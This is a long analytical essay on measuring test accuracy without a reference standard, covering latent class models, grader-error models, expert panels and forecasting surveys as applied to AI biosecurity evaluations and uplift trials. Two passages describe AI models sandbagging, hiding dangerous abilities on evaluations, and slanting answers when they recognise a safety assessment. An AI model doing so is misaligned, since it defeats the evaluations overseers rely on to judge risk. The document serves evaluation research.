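Each test is positive in 31% of the 10,000 people. If the tests were unrelated, any two of them would both be positive in 0.31 × 0.31 = 9.61% of people. They are actually both positive in 19.9%, and the difference, 0.199 − 0.0961 = 0.1029, is their covariance. Under conditional independence, two tests agree more often than chance only because both respond to the disease, so their covariance is p(1 − p)JJ′, where J and J′ are the values for the two tests. This gives 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.1029, which matches the observed covariance.

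The covariances alone can't distinguish a common disease with poor tests from a rarer one with better tests. The researcher also needs the third central moment, which can be calculated from the same data. To calculate it, the researcher scores each person's three test results as 1 or 0, subtracts 0.31 from each, multiplies the three differences together, and averages the products across people. The average is 0.028812, and in theory it equals p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)JJ′J″.

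Squaring the third moment and dividing by the product of the three covariances makes every J cancel:

(1 − 2p)² ÷ [p(1 − p)] = 0.028812² ÷ 0.1029³ = 0.7619

Since (1 − 2p)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), it follows that p(1 − p) = 1 ÷ 4.7619 = 0.21. The prevalence p is therefore 0.3 or 0.7, because 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

Two solutions predict exactly the same counts, so the data cannot be used to choose between them. If the prevalence is 0.3, the tests have the example's original sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.9. If it is 0.7, they have a sensitivity of 0.1 and a specificity of 0.2. This second solution swaps the labels, so that the "ill" class contains the healthy people. Researchers rule it out by assumption. For example, *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) requires each test to be positive at least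 as often in ill people as in healthy ones.

That is usually safe in medicine. But the mathematics only separates people into two groups, and someone has to use outside knowledge to decide which group is ill.

The calculation also becomes unreliable when the tests are weak. If each J were 0.2 instead of 0.7, the covariances would be 0.0084 and the third moment 0.000672. In a small sample, random variation would be much larger than these values.

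### Tests that fail together

Suppose three tests never give a false positive and all catch the same 70% of true cases. If 30% of 10,000 people are ill, all three tests are positive for 2,100 people and negative for the other 7,900. The latent class model fits these counts perfectly with a prevalence of 21% and no errors in any test. It counts the 900 ill people whom every test missed as healthy.

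Less extreme overlap is common because some cases are harder to detect than others. Suppose that half of the ill people have severe disease, which each of three tests catches 95% of the time, and half have mild disease, which each catches 45% of the time. The average sensitivity is then 0.70. The tests' errors are independent within each group but not among ill people as a whole, because a person whom one test misses is more likely to have mild disease and so to be missed by the others. If the specificity is 0.95 and the true prevalence is 30%, the standard two-class model again fits the results exactly, but it estimates a sensitivity of 0.87, a specificity of 0.93 and a prevalence of 22%.

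Medical researchers have nevertheless relied heavily on the assumption of independence. In *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014), van Smeden and colleagues reviewed 64 diagnostic studies that used these models. Well over half assumed two classes with independent errors, and more than a quarter reported nothing readers could use to check the assumptions or the model's performance.

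Goodness-of-fit tests, which compare the observed counts with those the fitted model predicts, offer limited protection against violations of the model's assumptions. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (2016) used simulations based on three real datasets and found that, at the sample sizes typical of diagnostic studies, these tests lack the power to detect violations large enough to matter.

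Okkaoglu and colleagues asked whether the checks identify which tests have related errors. They simulated four tests, of which only tests 1 and 2 had related errors, and only among ill people. For each of 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence, accuracy and strength of the relationship, they generated 1,000 datasets and fitted the independence model. Three common checks identified the correct pair in only 10% to 12% of datasets and wrongly flagged tests 3 and 4 in 50% to 65%.

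This probably happens because tests 1 and 2 agree so often that the fitted classes come to represent what those two have in common. The classes then don't fully account for the ordinary agreement between tests 3 and 4. Consistent with this, the checks worked better when tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than the other two. The independence model tended to overestimate the sensitivities of the related tests, by 9 percentage points in the median case and by about 40 in the worst few per cent of cases.

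A researcher can add terms to the model for tests whose errors are related, but each term adds another unknown to estimate. Including a term for every possible pair of tests usually leaves too little information to estimate anything, so the researcher has to know in advance which tests are likely to fail together, based on how they work.

### Children with suspected tuberculosis

Tuberculosis is hard to confirm in young children. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy in Childhood Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (Schumacher, Van Smeden and colleagues, 2016) applied a latent class model to the results of five tests on 749 children admitted to a Cape Town hospital with suspected lung tuberculosis. Three of the tests detect the bacterium in sputum: culture, microscopy, and a DNA test called Xpert. The other two were a chest X-ray and a skin test.

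| Test | Share of children positive | Estimated sensitivity (95% interval) | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 16% | 60% (46–76) | Close to 100% |
| Xpert | 14% | 49% (38–62) | Close to 100% |
| Microscopy | 6% | 22% (16–30) | Close to 100% |
| Chest X-ray | 33% | 64% (55–73) | 78% |
| Skin test | 43% | 75% (61–84) | 69% |

The model's estimate of prevalence was 27% (interval 21% to 35%), or about 200 children. Culture, the best available reference standard, was positive in only 122, so the analysis implies that culture missed tuberculosis in roughly 80 children.

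This is a sensible use of the method, because doctors had good independent reasons to think that culture misses many children, and the sample of 749 was fairly large. But the estimates depend partly on prior beliefs, which the Bayesian analysis combined with the data. The estimated specificities of the three sputum tests were close to 100%, in line with those beliefs. The three tests can also fail together, because a child who produces little sputum, or sputum with few bacteria, may test negative on all of them.

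From these estimates, Schumacher and colleagues concluded that 46% of the children without tuberculosis had been treated for it, which they regard as substantial overtreatment. If the model wrongly classified some of those treated children as not having tuberculosis, treating them was correct.

### What the two classes stand for

The skin test detects the body's response to tuberculosis bacteria, so it can be positive in a child who is infected but not ill. If a researcher added three more such tests to the five, the strongest pattern in the data might be the difference between infected and uninfected children. The two classes would then match that difference more closely, although the researcher would still call them "tuberculosis" and "no tuberculosis".

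The name given to a class is an interpretation. *Accuracy of parasitological and immunological tests for the screening of human schistosomiasis*, a study of immigrants and refugees from African countries, describes the match between the two classes and the presence or absence of disease as an assumption. Medical researchers can usually find support for such an assumption. For example, pathologists know what causes tuberculosis, and some patients have it beyond doubt, so researchers can check that those patients fall into the expected class.

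### AI models in place of patients

Applied to dangerous-capability evaluations, with AI models as the patients, the method would, with luck, separate dangerous models from safe ones.

A sample of 20 frontier models would be far too small. Even with 749 children, the interval for the sensitivity of culture was 30 percentage points wide. Such intervals narrow roughly with the square root of the sample size, so the interval for 20 models would be about six times as wide, which is more than the full range from 0 to 100%. A Bayesian analysis would still produce neat estimates, but they would mostly reflect the researcher's prior beliefs.

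A researcher who includes older and weaker models has many more to study, and statisticians have already analysed these models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. They mostly use factor analysis or similar methods, which replace the two hidden classes with one or more hidden quantities that vary by degree. Psychologists developed factor analysis after noticing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The factor that best summarises this tendency typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human scores.

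For AI models, the share of variance explained by a single factor is often higher. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten benchmarks and attributed 75% of the variance to one factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) used a different collection of results and found that one factor explained almost 70%, though up to three factors were distinguishable from random noise.

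None of these batteries was designed to measure danger, but their results suggest that a latent class model applied to a set of biology evaluations would separate generally strong AI models from generally weak ones. *Safetywashing* (2024) gives some reason to expect the same from tests made for other purposes, since it found that many AI safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and training compute.

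General ability may be a good enough stand-in for ranking models by danger, because a stronger model is usually more dangerous, but a capability threshold requires a cut-off. The latent class model puts the boundary wherever it best explains the data, which depends on the models in the sample. If the researcher included a hundred weak models from 2023, the boundary might fall between those and everything released since. The real threshold could be well above or below it. The capability also varies by degree, like the severe and mild disease in the earlier example, so forcing the models into two classes would distort the estimated error rates.

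Model size explains part of the common factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he controlled for parameter count. He argues that earlier factor analyses often measured little more than size. His proposed statistical model, in which size influences several distinct capabilities, fitted the data better and predicted scores on unseen tasks more accurately.

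This is an improvement, and a similar approach might eventually separate a model's laboratory skill from its general strength. But a correlation of 0.48 is still considerable, and Krakauer points out that, besides size, models share overlapping training text and that developers build each one to improve on its predecessors. Later models are better at everything, which raises the correlation between any two benchmarks even if the skills they measure are unrelated. He also found that the leading component's share on a four-benchmark set fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when models specialised in reasoning appeared. That could mean capabilities are becoming easier to tell apart, but the later group contained only four models.

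Related benchmarks may still have correlated errors even after a researcher accounts for the general factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found this for GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two question sets that both reward accurate recall of specialised knowledge. A model that does unusually well on one, given its general ability, tends to do unusually well on the other. A battery of biology tests would almost certainly show the same kind of conditional dependence.

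Sandbagging creates a problem that more data can't solve. Suppose the table of 10,000 people actually included 4,000 cases instead of 3,000, and the extra 1,000 concealed their condition so well that their test results were indistinguishable from those of healthy people. The counts in the "People" column would stay the same, and the latent class model would still give a sensitivity of 0.8, although the true figure would be 0.625. In the same way, dangerous AI models that conceal their abilities on every evaluation would make the evaluations seem more sensitive than they are.

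### Estimating the errors of graders

The same mathematics is more useful inside an uplift study, where participants' answers take the place of patients and graders take the place of tests. Participants may produce hundreds of written answers or plans, and someone has to decide which are good. Graders make mistakes, and experts may disagree about whether a plan would work.

Dawid and Skene proposed a latent class model of this kind in 1979. Each answer has a hidden true grade, and each grader has an error table that gives, for each possible true grade, the probability that the grader will award each grade. The usual procedure starts with a provisional grade for each answer, such as the majority vote. It estimates each grader's error table by comparing their grades with the provisional ones, then recalculates the provisional grades, giving more weight to reliable graders. It repeats these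 two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose grader A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 in recognising workable plans, while graders B and C have 0.70 on both measures. A passes a plan, and B and C fail it. If half of all plans are workable, the odds that this one is workable are (0.95 ÷ 0.05) × (0.30 ÷ 0.70)², or about 3.5 to 1. That is a probability of 78%, although the majority rejected the plan.

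Several of the earlier difficulties are smaller here. There are many answers from many participants, a researcher can often find out whether a particular answer is correct, and an answer can't deliberately hide its quality. The estimated error rates can also be used to correct the measured uplift, which grading errors shrink. If 20% of plans are truly workable without the AI model and 30% with it, graders with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 will pass 24% and 31%, so the uplift appears to be 7 percentage points instead of 10. Dividing by J, which is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7, restores the correct figure.

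A detailed marking scale makes the estimation harder. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, notes that on a scale with K points, each grader's error table has K² cells, so a five-point scale requires 25. With a few hundred answers, most cells contain little data. Ahn ran a test with AI models as graders, which researchers now often use because human experts are expensive. On 1,600 news summaries, the Dawid–Skene scores had a rank correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, compared with 0.521 for a simple average of the AI graders' scores. On samples of 50 summaries, the advantage almost vanished, with correlations of 0.529 and 0.526.

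His own method treats quality as a single scale and describes each grader with K numbers instead of K². It reached 0.550 on the small samples, a modest gain. A trial with only a few dozen answers per group might do better to ask graders for a pass or fail, which leaves only a sensitivity and a specificity to estimate for each grader.

### When graders share mistakes

Dependence remains the most serious problem, and it is severe with AI graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. Kohli scored their answers on 1,000 pairs against the majority view of 100 people for each pair. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The effective number of independent judges is k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ], where k is the number of judges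 and φ is the average correlation, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, barely better than its best member, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Across four datasets, the Dawid–Skene method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between a panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

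Some of these shared errors may be defensible answers, because people disagree to varying degrees about the sentence pairs, and it could be reasonable for nine models to differ from a narrow human majority. But Kohli also found an effective number of 2.0 on a test of preferences between two responses. Human annotators had effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8 on the sentence tasks, so people's mistakes appear to be considerably more varied than the models'.

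*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) similarly found that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, the difference was statistically significant only if the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors. An uplift study similarly compares two groups, so unanimous AI graders could make a chance difference look like real uplift.

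Shared errors can also bias the estimate in one direction. AI assistance probably makes plans more fluent, and graders may mistake fluency for competence. If the graders' specificity in the example above falls from 0.9 to 0.8 for plans written with AI help, they pass 38% of those plans and the uplift appears to be 14 points. Dividing by 0.7 as before gives a corrected uplift of 20 points, twice the true value. If every grader passes the same polished but unworkable plans, the Dawid–Skene method classifies those plans as good and does not detect the graders' errors.

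Two graders would be enough if the trial's two groups could serve as Hui and Walter's two populations, but that requires graders to be equally accurate in both groups, which is in doubt. The method also requires the groups to have different success rates, so it cannot estimate the graders' error rates when the AI model provides no uplift, and its estimates are unstable when the uplift is small.

A better remedy is to mix in answers of known quality, including fluent bad ones and clumsy good ones, without telling the graders which they are. If the graders passed 10 out of 50 fluent but unworkable plans, their false-pass rate for such plans would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 34%. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method, because the right method depends on whether most judges make the same errors or only a few do.

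*ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, recommends, wherever possible, using an algorithm rather than human or AI graders to check the files an agent produces. This suits tasks with a definite output, such as a DNA sequence that must meet stated requirements. No such check exists for a plan for several weeks of laboratory work, so the known answers have to come from people who have done the work or from an experiment.

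## Expert panels as the standard

Cardiologists diagnose heart failure from symptoms, a physical examination and an ultrasound scan of the heart together, because no single test is conclusive. Breathlessness, fatigue and swollen ankles also occur in many other conditions, and the scan can look abnormal in people who do not have heart failure. Researchers evaluating a new test for heart failure therefore often use a panel diagnosis as the reference standard, in which several specialists study each patient's records and decide whether the condition is present.

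A panel can treat a borderline scan as unimportant in one patient and decisive in another, whereas a fixed rule gives the result the same weight in every patient. In *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) consider this flexibility an advantage because it resembles how doctors work. They also warn that panels are time-consuming and more subjective than rules or statistical models, so their verdicts may be harder to reproduce.

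### Who sits on the panel, and what they see

*Early recognition of heart failure in patients with diabetes type 2* planned a panel of two cardiologists and a general practitioner. *Triage of frail elderly with reduced exercise tolerance in primary care (TREE)* had a panel of a cardiologist, a lung specialist and a general practitioner, because it also looked for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which causes breathlessness as heart failure does.

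Panel members usually read a written summary and don't meet the patient. Of the studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, only about one in nine also gave the panel raw results such as X-ray images, and about a quarter gave it information from later follow-up. The TREE panel used six months of follow-up to see whether patients had responded to treatment, which is a clue to whether they had the disease. Follow-up makes a verdict more credible, but some patients drop out and doctors order extra tests for only some, so the panel may know much more about one patient than another.

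Researchers must also decide whether to show the panel the result of the index test. If they do, incorporation bias can make the test look more accurate than it is, as it does when a composite standard includes the index test. If they don't, the panel loses useful evidence and may misdiagnose more people. The panel in the diabetes study did not see the results of the index test, NT-proBNP, a blood test that measures a substance the heart releases under strain. In *Quantifying Hemodynamic Cardiac Stress and Cardiomyocyte Injury*, the two specialists who made the diagnoses could see patients' results on this kind of blood test, so their diagnoses would not be a fair check of its accuracy.

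Taylor, Roalfe and colleagues (2016), in *Primary care REFerral for EchocaRdiogram (REFER) in heart failure*, found a way to measure the effect. Three cardiologists independently assessed 304 patients from 28 general practices in England. They received the evidence in three steps and recorded a verdict after each. They first saw the general clinical findings, the heart tracing and the ultrasound scan. They then learned whether the patient was male, had had a heart attack, or had crackling lungs or swollen ankles, which were the inputs to a decision rule under evaluation. They received the NT-proBNP result last.

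The apparent accuracy of both the rule and the blood test rose at each step. When the cardiologists saw the blood result, the test's specificity at its higher cut-off rose by a statistically significant amount. By the end they had diagnosed heart failure in 104 patients. Measured against the final diagnoses, the test had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 92% at that cut-off. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the cardiologists had used the test result to make the diagnoses. But the result is informative, so some of the diagnoses they changed may have been corrections. Revealing the evidence in steps shows how much the panel relied on the test, but not whether that reliance was justified.

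### How panels reach a verdict

Bertens and colleagues reviewed 81 diagnostic studies that used expert panels. Of the 63 that gave the panel's size, 29 had two members and 18 had three, and the largest panel had nine. In 51 studies the experts decided together in a meeting, and in 17 the researchers combined individual judgements. Only 29 studies explained what happened when experts disagreed. Of the 53 that stated which results the panel saw, 23 withheld the result of the test being evaluated. Key information that others would need to repeat the procedure exactly was missing from 83% of the studies.

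An update published in 2025, *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, covers another 318 studies. In 29% of them, two experts or fewer judged each patient, in 55% three or four did, and in 16% five or more. The update sorts the procedures into four types:

| Procedure | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Experts judge independently, and a rule such as a majority vote combines their verdicts | 33% |
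| Experts discuss every case and try to agree | 27% |
| Experts judge independently, then discuss only the cases on which they disagree | 11% |
| Experts judge independently, and another expert settles disagreements | 8% |
| Unclear or not reported | 21% |

There is little evidence about which of these works best. In theory, adding members should help. If each expert judges 80% of patients correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority of a three-person panel is right about 90% of the time, and the majority of a five-person panel about 94%. In practice the gain is smaller, because experts who read the same summary share some of their mistakes.

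Some researchers have excluded patients on whom the panel could not agree. The 2025 update strongly advises against this, because tests tend to get those patients wrong. Suppose the panel agrees on 80 of 100 ill patients and disagrees on the other 20, and a test detects 76 of the first group and 10 of the second. The test's sensitivity is 86%, but it appears to be 95% if the disputed patients are excluded.

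Forcing a yes-or-no verdict can also bias the results, because a patient the panel is 55% sure about then counts the same as one it is 99% sure about. Only about 5% of the studies in the update recorded how certain the experts were. In *Strategy to recognize and initiate treatment of chronic heart failure*, the panel stated its suspicion of heart failure as a percentage at two points before the final verdict, which let the researchers see which investigations had changed its mind.

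### Agreement is not accuracy

Researchers often measure agreement between experts with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa varies widely in studies of heart failure. In *Large language model detects previously undiagnosed heart failure with preserved ejection fraction*, two cardiologists reviewed 500 patients whom an AI system had flagged as having one form of the disease, and their kappa was 0.85. In *Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations*, eight hospital doctors judged 40 written scenarios. Kappa was 0.47 between consultants and middle-grade doctors, 0.23 between consultants and junior doctors, and 0.10 between middle-grade and junior doctors.

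When the doctors judged five of the scenarios a second time, the two juniors were perfectly consistent, with a kappa of 1, while the three consultants had a kappa of 0.53. This doesn't show that the juniors were better diagnosticians, because a panel can repeat the same mistake each time. Low reproducibility is more informative, because a panel that contradicts itself on the same files must be wrong at least once. The TREE researchers planned to check reproducibility by giving their panel a random 10% of patients again. Most studies don't do this, and only 17 of the 81 in the 2013 review gave any figure for agreement.

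Experts agree much more often after discussing their cases. Handels, Wolfs and colleagues (2014) asked three specialists to assess 11 patients with suspected dementia, using records that included two years of follow-up (*Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*). Working alone, all three gave the same answer to 52% of the questions about the syndrome, cause and course of the disease. After meeting to discuss the cases, they agreed on 94%.

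The meeting added no new facts about the patients, and the experts' average confidence was 85% both before and after it. Talking may have corrected some oversights, but the researchers had no better diagnosis to check this against. Some of the agreement also came from the scoring, which allowed a mixed diagnosis of Alzheimer's and vascular disease to count as either one. One of the three experts thought that the members had not contributed equally to the discussion. If a panel's most forceful member is mistaken, a meeting can increase agreement while making the verdict less accurate.

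### Experts and forecasters predict a laboratory trial

Specialists can also judge the risks of AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has recruited several large groups to do so. Unusually, part of one survey could be checked against the results of a trial. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, was running an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them had internet access, and some could also use AI models. Before the results came in, the institute asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

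*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the results. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, usually on general questions rather than in one speciality.

| | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
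| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most respondents overestimated the novices and greatly overestimated the AI models. The virologists, who presumably knew the most about the laboratory work, made the least accurate predictions for both groups.

Chance could account for a good deal of this ranking, since there were only 17 virologists. Parry and colleagues found that the difference between the virologists and everyone else was not quite statistically significant for the group with AI (p = 0.065) and clearly not significant for the group without it (p = 0.18). The evidence for a difference between superforecasters and all the domain experts was weaker still. The order of the three groups held in more than 75% of random resamples of the data, which makes it likely but not certain. The ranking also rests on a single trial,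 in which anyone generally doubtful about novices would have done well.

The virologists also predicted uplift better than the table suggests. Their two medians differ by 10 percentage points, compared with 8 for the superforecasters and 15 for the whole sample. In relative terms, the virologists' medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, and the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. The trial found no significant difference. Comparing medians is only a rough guide to what individuals predicted, but it suggests that the virologists mainly misjudged how hard the work is for beginners. That matters less for a capability threshold than misjudging uplift would, because the threshold concerns what the AI model adds.

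### From the laboratory to an outbreak

The survey also asked for the probability that people would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. An outbreak counted as large if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, after the respondents had learned the trial's results, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

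That is a modest response to a result that had surprised most of them. Their forecasts of the chance that novices could produce a live virus fell by much more. Presumably they saw laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles to an attack. The question also covered laboratory accidents, which have little to do with the skill of novices using AI models.

Parry and colleagues then asked how the respondents' estimates would change if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models and gave different results. If 25% of the novices with AI succeeded and 5% of those without it, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate of the probability of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices with AI succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. The respondents expected far fewer novices with AI to succeed, with median forecasts of 7% for a trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

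These answers show that informed people consider such a trial relevant to catastrophic risk, and roughly how relevant. That is useful when designing a capability threshold, but it is not evidence that their forecasts are accurate. If the yearly probability were 0.3%, such an outbreak would occur about once in 330 years. If none occurred in 2028, we would have little more reason to favor a forecast of 0.3% over one of 1.5%, since the first gives that outcome a 99.7% chance and the second gives it 98.5%.

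The middle half of the forecasts also covered a much narrower range in the second survey. Parry and colleagues attribute this to respondents seeing both the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The results are a good reason to converge, because they gave everyone the same new fact, but other people's forecasts are a weaker one. Respondents learned of both together, so the effect of each is unknown.

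Suppose the true probability is 1% and three forecasters say 0.1%, 0.6% and 2%. After comparing notes, they revise their forecasts to 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4%. The forecasts are now much closer together, but the median has moved from 0.6% to 0.3%, further from the truth. In medicine, an autopsy or a patient's later illness can sometimes expose a mistake like this. When the catastrophe has never been observed, there is no outcome to check the forecasts against, so the closer agreement would look like progress.

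### Do good forecasters know more about catastrophe?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast both near-term events and long-term risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scores the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by then. The correlations between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had tended to share a distinct view of long-term risks, that view would deserve extra weight, but they had much the same views on catastrophe as the least accurate.

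So far, a good forecasting record gives little reason to prefer one person's estimate of catastrophic risk to another's. This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for long-term risks, because only 38 questions had been settled. Many of them were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

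Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Across four AI benchmark results, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. For example, superforecasters had given AI systems a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the systems reached it.

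In the laboratory survey, by contrast, respondents expected too much of AI, and the superforecasters came closest because they expected least. Their success may owe as much to low expectations of AI as to skill at judging laboratory work. Because the errors in the tournament and the survey ran in opposite directions, there is no simple correction to apply. Someone who had learned from the tournament to revise all forecasts about AI upwards would have done worse on the trial.

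An earlier study by the institute casts doubt on conditional forecasts too, in which people say what they would believe if something happened. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the test of practical laboratory problems described earlier.

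The median respondent did not expect this until after 2030, but when Williams and colleagues ran the comparison, they found that existing models had already done it. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025.

By the experts' own reasoning, the risk should then have been about five times higher. Yet the institute's later survey, which began after o3's result, again produced a median of 0.3% for 2028. The respondents were different, and the later group had a larger share of superforecasters, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. Still, experts may find a capability less alarming once it exists than when they imagined it. A developer that set a threshold from such forecasts would be relying on a reaction that might not occur.

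### A present patient and an unseen event

A panel of cardiologists judges whether a patient is ill now from that patient's scans and blood tests. The respondents in the institute's surveys forecast an event that nobody has seen, and they had only indirect evidence.

Experts' estimates also depend heavily on factors other than a model's abilities. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded against attempts to bypass their models' safeguards and the law required synthetic DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The models in the two scenarios would be equally capable. The forecasts are therefore useful for choosing safeguards, but they are a poor standard for judging whether an evaluation has measured a capability correctly.

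Cardiologists also get some feedback, because they see many patients whose heart failure later becomes unmistakable and can learn from the ones they misjudged. No biosecurity expert has followed a series of dangerous AI models to see which led to attacks. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on, and that few people know both AI and the relevant field well enough.

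A panel could come much closer to the medical approach by judging a present capability instead. Its members might read records of an AI model's work with novices and its answers to technical questions, then decide whether it could seriously help someone with basic training make a known pathogen. The advice from medicine would then apply almost unchanged. Each expert would state a probability before any discussion, the panel would keep the AI models on which its members disagreed, and it would judge some models twice without knowing it.

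Withholding the index test would be harder, because almost everything a panel could learn about a model's abilities comes from evaluations. A panel that did not see the benchmark under test would probably see others with similar flaws. The best alternative is observations of people using the model, but the panel would still need to know what novices can do without help, which the virologists in the survey greatly overestimated. A sensible precaution would be to include some novices' work with known laboratory results, and to check the panel's verdicts on that work before trusting the rest.

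### AI-simulated experts

Because suitable experts are scarce and expensive, some researchers have used language models in their place. A researcher gives the model a description of an expert and the evidence, then asks it for a probability. Repeating this with different descriptions produces a panel in minutes. At a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues, some participants objected that the method is new and unproven, but there was also strong interest in finding out whether it works.

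The evidence so far is partly encouraging, but nobody has yet shown that the probabilities language models give are themselves right. As Jackson and colleagues recount, Capstick and colleagues showed that language models could supply useful starting estimates for statistical models, but tested this on well-defined tasks such as clinical classification. Selby and colleagues found that the estimates favoured subjects well covered in the training data and differed from one AI model to another. In cybersecurity, Quarks and colleagues obtained estimates that were consistent with one another and moved in plausible directions.

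A language model's agreement with human experts would not show that its forecasts are accurate. The model has probably read many of the experts' published opinions, so it may reproduce their consensus, including any mistakes. If its training data included the institute's 2025 study, it might well answer 0.3% when asked about epidemics, and that answer would add no evidence beyond the human panel's own estimate.

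A larger simulated panel doesn't solve the problem either. Twenty experts simulated by one language model all draw on the same training, so their answers aren't independent. Similarly, the nine AI judges in Kohli's experiment were worth only about two independent ones. A narrow range of answers from the panel mostly shows that the model is consistent with itself.

Jackson and colleagues also warn of a circularity specific to AI risk, because the systems supplying the estimates are of the same kind as the systems being assessed. A language model that misunderstands laboratory work could give novices poor advice and also misjudge how much that advice would help them. More capable models may also recognise when their answers will be used in a safety assessment and slant them accordingly. Human panels have biases too, but those biases don't come from the system being judged.

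Researchers could at least test simulated experts in the same way as human ones, by asking them to predict the results of an uplift trial before anyone publishes it. The models would need to have finished training before the trial began, and their errors could be compared with those of virologists and superforecasters. Good scores over several trials would justify using simulated experts for similar questions about laboratory skill, but not for estimating the probability of an outbreak, because human forecasters have no record of accuracy on that question to compare them with.

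## Randomised uplift trials

Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey had to guess how much AI models would help novices in a laboratory. An uplift trial measures this directly, so nobody has to recognise a dangerous model. If a machine can check the result, for example by counting the living cells in a sample, the researchers don't need graders either.

### What random assignment secures

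Suppose researchers watch 200 novices and find that 30% of those who chose to use an AI model succeeded, compared with 15% of the rest. The model may have helped, but more able or determined people may also have been more likely to use it, and they would have done better anyway.

Statisticians describe this problem in terms of potential outcomes. Each person has two potential outcomes, the result they would get with the model and the result they would get without it. The difference is the model's effect on that person, but researchers can see only one of the two results. If they randomly assign people to work with or without the model, the groups will on average be equal in ability, motivation and everything else, including things nobody measured. The difference between the groups' success rates is then an unbiased estimate of the average effect, which means it would be right on average over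 many repetitions of the trial. A single trial can still be wrong by chance, and small trials often are.

The guarantee that randomisation provides covers only the task, the participants and the models in the trial. A perfectly conducted trial of pipetting shows how much AI helps people to pipette, but not whether pipetting matters much to causing a catastrophe.

The first trials on biological weapons used written tasks. In 2024, the policy institute RAND had small teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some without, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. That year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, comparing those given GPT-4 and the internet with those given only the internet. The GPT-4 groups scored higher by an average of less than one point out of ten, but none of the differences was statistically significant.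 Both studies tested models that are long out of date, and neither required laboratory work.

### The Active Site trial

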